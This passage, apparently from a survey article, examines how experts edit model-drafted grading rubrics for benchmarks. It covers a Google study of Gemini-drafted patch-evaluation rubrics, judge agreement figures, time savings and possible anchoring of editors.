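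The most detailed study of editing is Google's *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2025). Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted rubrics for 50 software bugs, using the bug report and the accepted fix. One developer edited each draft, and another checked the edits.

The developers changed 44 of the 50 drafts, but the median edit amounted to only 14% of the draft's length, and no draft needed a complete rewrite. They deleted material from 39 rubrics, reworded 14 and added to only three. In 31 rubrics they removed unnecessary demands, such as "changes must be minimal". In ten they loosened criteria that accepted only fixes resembling the reference, and in nine they corrected factual errors, including invented explanations of the bug.

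Gemini then used the rubrics to judge 115 patches that had already passed the relevant test. Three raters had decided which patches were valid.

| | Draft rubrics | Edited rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the raters (kappa) | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Share of valid patches accepted | 66% | 93% |
| Share of accepted patches that were valid | 60% | 65% |

Editing the rubrics mostly stopped the judge from rejecting good patches that differed from the reference. It did much less to stop the judge from accepting bad patches, as we would expect if people deleted excessive requirements but rarely added missing ones.

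The comparison favours the edited rubrics, because the raters used those same rubrics to decide which patches were valid. An earlier part of the study shows that verdicts can depend on the rubric used. Three raters each wrote their own rubric for five bugs and judged 52 patches with it, then judged the same patches again with a colleague's rubric. Their two sets of verdicts agreed only moderately (kappa between 0.35 and 0.49). Verdicts from raters who had never seen any of the rubrics and judged the patches in their own way would be a more independent standard.

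Errors also remained after editing. The raters initially disagreed on 34 of the 115 patches, and eight of these disagreements came from unclear or incomplete rubrics. In a larger set of patches, one edited rubric still required changes that some fixes didn't need, so the judge wrongly rejected patches. Similarly, Hisada and colleagues report that specialists working on the Japanese adaptation of HealthBench adopted the model's proposal for 80.7% of the criteria and rewrote only 4.4% from scratch, but the independent reviewers still objected to some of the adopted criteria.

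Voting on generated criteria can remove spurious ones but can't add missing ones. For *MedDialogRubrics* (2026), a benchmark of medical consultations, three experts voted to keep or delete each generated criterion and could suggest changes to its wording. A criterion needed two votes to stay, which is a low threshold, since random voting would keep half the criteria on average.

A model can make a person's criteria worse by revising them. When *ResearchRubrics* (2025) had a model expand human-written criteria with qualifications and examples, agreement between human and model graders fell by 15 to 20%. But including short, concrete examples in the criteria improved agreement by 2 to 4%. A developer who edits a generated rubric and then has a model polish it should probably check it again.

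### Time saved and the pull of the draft

Several projects report that model-written drafts save time, but none measured how much. *Rubricon* claims "enormous" savings over writing from scratch, and *Xpertbench* (2026), a benchmark of expert-level tasks, reports reduced effort. *PPT-Eval* (2026), which tests agents on PowerPoint tasks, reports that drafts greatly sped up the work, but six experts still spent about 150 hours on two rounds of review. *DOGBENCH*'s maintainers needed 30 to 60 minutes for each rubric, even with a draft that a model had made from their own comments.

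To measure how much time a draft saves, researchers would have to time experts writing rubrics for the same tasks with and without one, and check that the finished rubrics were equally good. Shi and colleagues plan a timing study, but it would compare editing a rubric with judging many patches by hand.

These studies also did not measure anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever one sees first. Anchored editors would accept the draft's criteria as the ones that matter and overlook what is missing. Google's developers added something to only three of 50 rubrics, and the family doctors in Nagar and colleagues' study of hospital decisions added nothing. This is consistent with anchoring, but complete drafts would produce the same pattern. Shi and colleagues interpret the lack of additions as a sign that the drafts were too long rather than incomplete.

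With little extra effort, experts can list the most important requirements before they open the draft rubric, and they can test the edited rubric on responses of varying quality. The *PPT-Eval* annotators ran such a test by producing both complete and partial solutions and checking whether the scores made sense.

Researchers could measure anchoring directly by removing an essential criterion from a draft, asking one group of experts to edit the draft, and asking another group to write a rubric from scratch. Suppose 80% of the experts who start from scratch require step-free access on the walking tour, but only 40% of the editors add it back. The draft would then have caused half of the experts who would otherwise have included this requirement to leave it out.
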